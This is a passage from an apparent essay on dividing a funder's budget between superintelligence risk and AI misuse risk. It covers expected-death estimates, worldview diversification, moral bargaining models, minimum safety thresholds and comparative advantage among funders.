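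With 8 billion people alive, the high estimates imply 2 billion expected deaths from superintelligence and 240 million from misuse. Of the misuse deaths, 160 million come from extinction and 80 million from the recoverable disaster. The low estimates imply 32 million expected deaths from superintelligence and 80.8 million from misuse.

| Superintelligence's share of the budget | High estimates | Low estimates |
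|---|---|---|
| Counting present deaths | 2,000/2,240 = **89%** | 32/112.8 = **28%** |
| Counting only permanent loss | 25/27 = **93%** | 0.4/0.41 = **98%** |

If the risk from superintelligence is high, moral views make little difference to how the budget is divided, because extinction would kill so many people now alive. If that risk is low, moral views determine which problem gets most of the money. Someone who counts present deaths would spend mainly on preventing a recoverable disaster from misuse of narrow AI, while someone who counts only permanent loss would spend nothing on it.

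The 28% also depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance of a recoverable disaster, a high estimate that favors spending on misuse. The tournament's experts gave only a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Lowering the chance of a recoverable disaster to 2% raises superintelligence's share in that cell from 28% to 78%. The two risks get equal shares when the chance is about 8%.

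The 98% is fragile for a different reason, since it depends on civilization always recovering from the smaller disaster. If there were a 1% chance that it never did, the disaster would add 0.2 percentage points to the permanent risk from misuse, twenty times the existing 0.01%, and superintelligence's share would fall to 66%. With the high estimates, the same change would lower that share only from 93% to 92%.

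Few people hold either moral view in its pure form. If a funder counts future lives over the next four centuries, at ten billion per century, the loss from extinction rises from 8 billion lives to 48 billion. With the low estimates, superintelligence's share is then 69%.

A funder who can't decide which estimates to believe should average the expected deaths from each risk before calculating the shares. For someone who counts present deaths and thinks each column equally likely to be right, the averages are 1,016 million deaths from superintelligence and about 160 million from misuse, so superintelligence should get 86% of the budget. Averaging the two columns' shares instead would wrongly give 59%. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about his own formula, which uses the ratio of the expected values, not the expected value of the ratio. The high estimates have more influence because far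 more lives are at stake if they are right. Even someone who gives them only a one in ten chance should put 70% of the budget into superintelligence.

### Dividing money between moral views

Disagreement about values is harder to average, because people may have no common unit for measuring what is at stake. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes one response, which is to divide money among several sets of moral and practical assumptions according to how credible each seems. It uses four, concerned with global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. Misuse and misalignment both fall under catastrophic risk, so these four categories don't determine the split between them, but a funder could apply the same method to the two moral views in the table.

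Coefficient Giving's main argument for diversifying is that no neutral scale exists for comparing, say, animal suffering with the long-term future. It doesn't diversify to avoid ruin, as an investor would, because a philanthropist can take large risks to do more good. It accepts that the result will not be the best by any single standard, and it has no precise formula for the shares. It also thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area.

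The method gives different results depending on whether each manager accounts for the other's spending. Suppose a foundation accepts the low estimates and gives half its budget to a manager who counts present deaths and half to one who counts only permanent loss. If each divides their half as though it were the whole budget, the first gives 28% of it to superintelligence and the second gives 98%, so superintelligence gets 63% of the total. If each knows what the other will do, the first spends everything on misuse, because superintelligence will already get more than 28% of the total, and the second spends everything on superintelligence, so the foundation's budget is split evenly between the two risks.

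*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) shows that fixed budgets can also leave both causes worse off than necessary. Suppose that $10 million would remove four units of misalignment risk or two units of misuse risk in one year, and that the figures are reversed the next year. If the managers moved $10 million from misuse to misalignment in the first year and $10 million back in the second, each cause would lose two units of risk reduction in one year and gain four in the other.

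Sempere would prefer the foundation to estimate how much it values progress in each area and apply the same rate every year. He admits that such estimates for work on the long-term future are still very rudimentary. Organisations also need steady income to keep their staff, so a foundation that moved money every time the estimates changed would lose some of the gain.

Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund in May that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. It sets the split using models of moral weights, attitudes to risk and how much to discount distant benefits. Rethink Priorities has also built a tool that lets donors test a portfolio under different decision rules and different assumptions about how returns change with spending. The fund's three categories are too broad to separate AI misuse from misalignment, but funders could use the same approach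 to compare the two.

### Treating disagreement as a bargain

The two managers could negotiate instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a standard model of negotiation to one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets an imaginary negotiator. If p is the person's confidence in a theory, u is how good an option is according to that theory, and d is how good the outcome would be if the negotiators failed to agree, the person should choose the option that maximises

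p₁ ln(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ ln(u₂ − d₂)

This is the logarithmic rule again, with confidence in each theory replacing the size of each risk. Suppose returns are constant, a different one of two causes has value under each theory, and failing to agree leads to the worst outcome under both. Someone with 70% confidence in the first theory would then give its cause 70% of the money. If the theories had a common scale of value, maximising expected value would put all the money into one cause.

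Multiplying all the values in one theory by a billion does not change how the rule divides the budget. A theory that counts 10¹⁶ future lives therefore gets no extra money for the size of that number. This will appeal to funders who distrust such numbers, but it also means the division can't change when one theory is right that far more is at stake.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a version in which each theory starts with a share of the money proportional to the person's confidence in it. The negotiators then make any trades that both prefer. In one example, a donor is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her money between fertility treatment and contraception, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so the negotiators agree to spend everything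 on those.

Something similar could happen with AI. A person-affecting view might favour campaigning for superintelligence to arrive soon, so that people now alive can benefit from it, while the total view favours campaigning for delay. The two campaigns would oppose each other, so both negotiators might prefer to pay for protecting model weights. But when the only question is how to divide money between superintelligence and misuse, the managers with the low estimates have nothing to trade, because any move away from an even split that one of them prefers is worse in the other's view.

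Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are tentatively against bargaining, partly because the answer depends on which decisions people negotiate together. They imagine someone equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on helping homeless people or on reducing extinction risk. If she settles each choice separately, then under the bargaining model she tosses a coin for each. If she settles them together, she follows common-sense morality on the first and lets the two die, and follows utilitarianism on the second and spends the money on extinction risk, because those are the choices with the highest stakes under each theory. A foundation could likewise reach a different split between misuse and misalignment if it negotiated that split together with its global health budget, and no way of grouping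 the decisions is obviously right.

### A minimum level of safety

Engineers often set a maximum acceptable risk for each way a machine can fail, then spend whatever is needed to get below it. A funder or government could do the same by requiring, for example, that neither misuse nor superintelligence carry more than a 1% chance of extinction. They wouldn't have to compare the two risks or decide how much future generations matter. The rule would also keep them from spending all the money on a large risk while a smaller one is still far too dangerous.

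Such a limit takes no account of what safety costs. Under the high estimates, cutting the risk from misuse from 2% to 1% might cost about a billion dollars, if the biosecurity plan works as well as its designers hope. The risk from superintelligence is 25%. If each doubling of spending removed 5% of that original 25%, reaching 1% would take about 19 doublings from $1.8 billion, to many times the world's yearly output. Under the low estimates, both risks are already below 1%, so the rule would fund nothing, even if a cheap project could halve one of them.

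A limit is more useful to a regulator than to a charitable funder, because a regulator can stop a company from building a system until it meets the standard. A funder could instead guarantee each risk a minimum share of the budget. If the right split were 93% for misalignment and 7% for misuse, guaranteeing misuse 10% would be equivalent to losing about 0.4% of the budget. That is a small loss for protection in case the funder has badly underestimated misuse, though the guarantee should end if the field runs out of good projects.

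### Who should do which work

The other rules treat a budget as if one person controlled it, but governments, companies, charities and individuals are each better at some kinds of work. They achieve more in total if each does the work where its relative advantage is greatest. Suppose that an AI company with $10 million could remove ten units of misalignment risk or four of misuse risk, while a foundation with the same amount could remove three units of either. Although the company is better at both, they remove 13 units in total if the company works on misalignment and the foundation works on misuse, compared with seven if they swap.

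Governments have the clearest advantage in work that needs legal authority or very large purchases, such as compulsory DNA screening, national stockpiles and agreements to slow AI development. Companies are best placed to test and secure their own models. Charities can pay for work that has neither customers nor much political support. For individuals, skill can easily matter more than the difference between the causes. On the 2025 figures, an extra dollar did 2.3 times as much good on AI, but a ventilation engineer who would be five times as productive in biosecurity should still work there. Most machine learning researchers should work on AI.

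The weakness of this approach is that those best placed to do a job may not want to do it. AI companies profit from releasing their models quickly, and the United States government missed its own deadline for rules on DNA screening. If a foundation leaves respirators to governments and governments don't buy them, there will be no stockpile. A funder should therefore look at what others are actually doing and be willing to pay for work that others should have done. But a government that sees a charity building a stockpile may decide it doesn't need its own. The charity can reduce that risk by paying for a first batch and for tests of the equipment, and making further money conditional on public funding.
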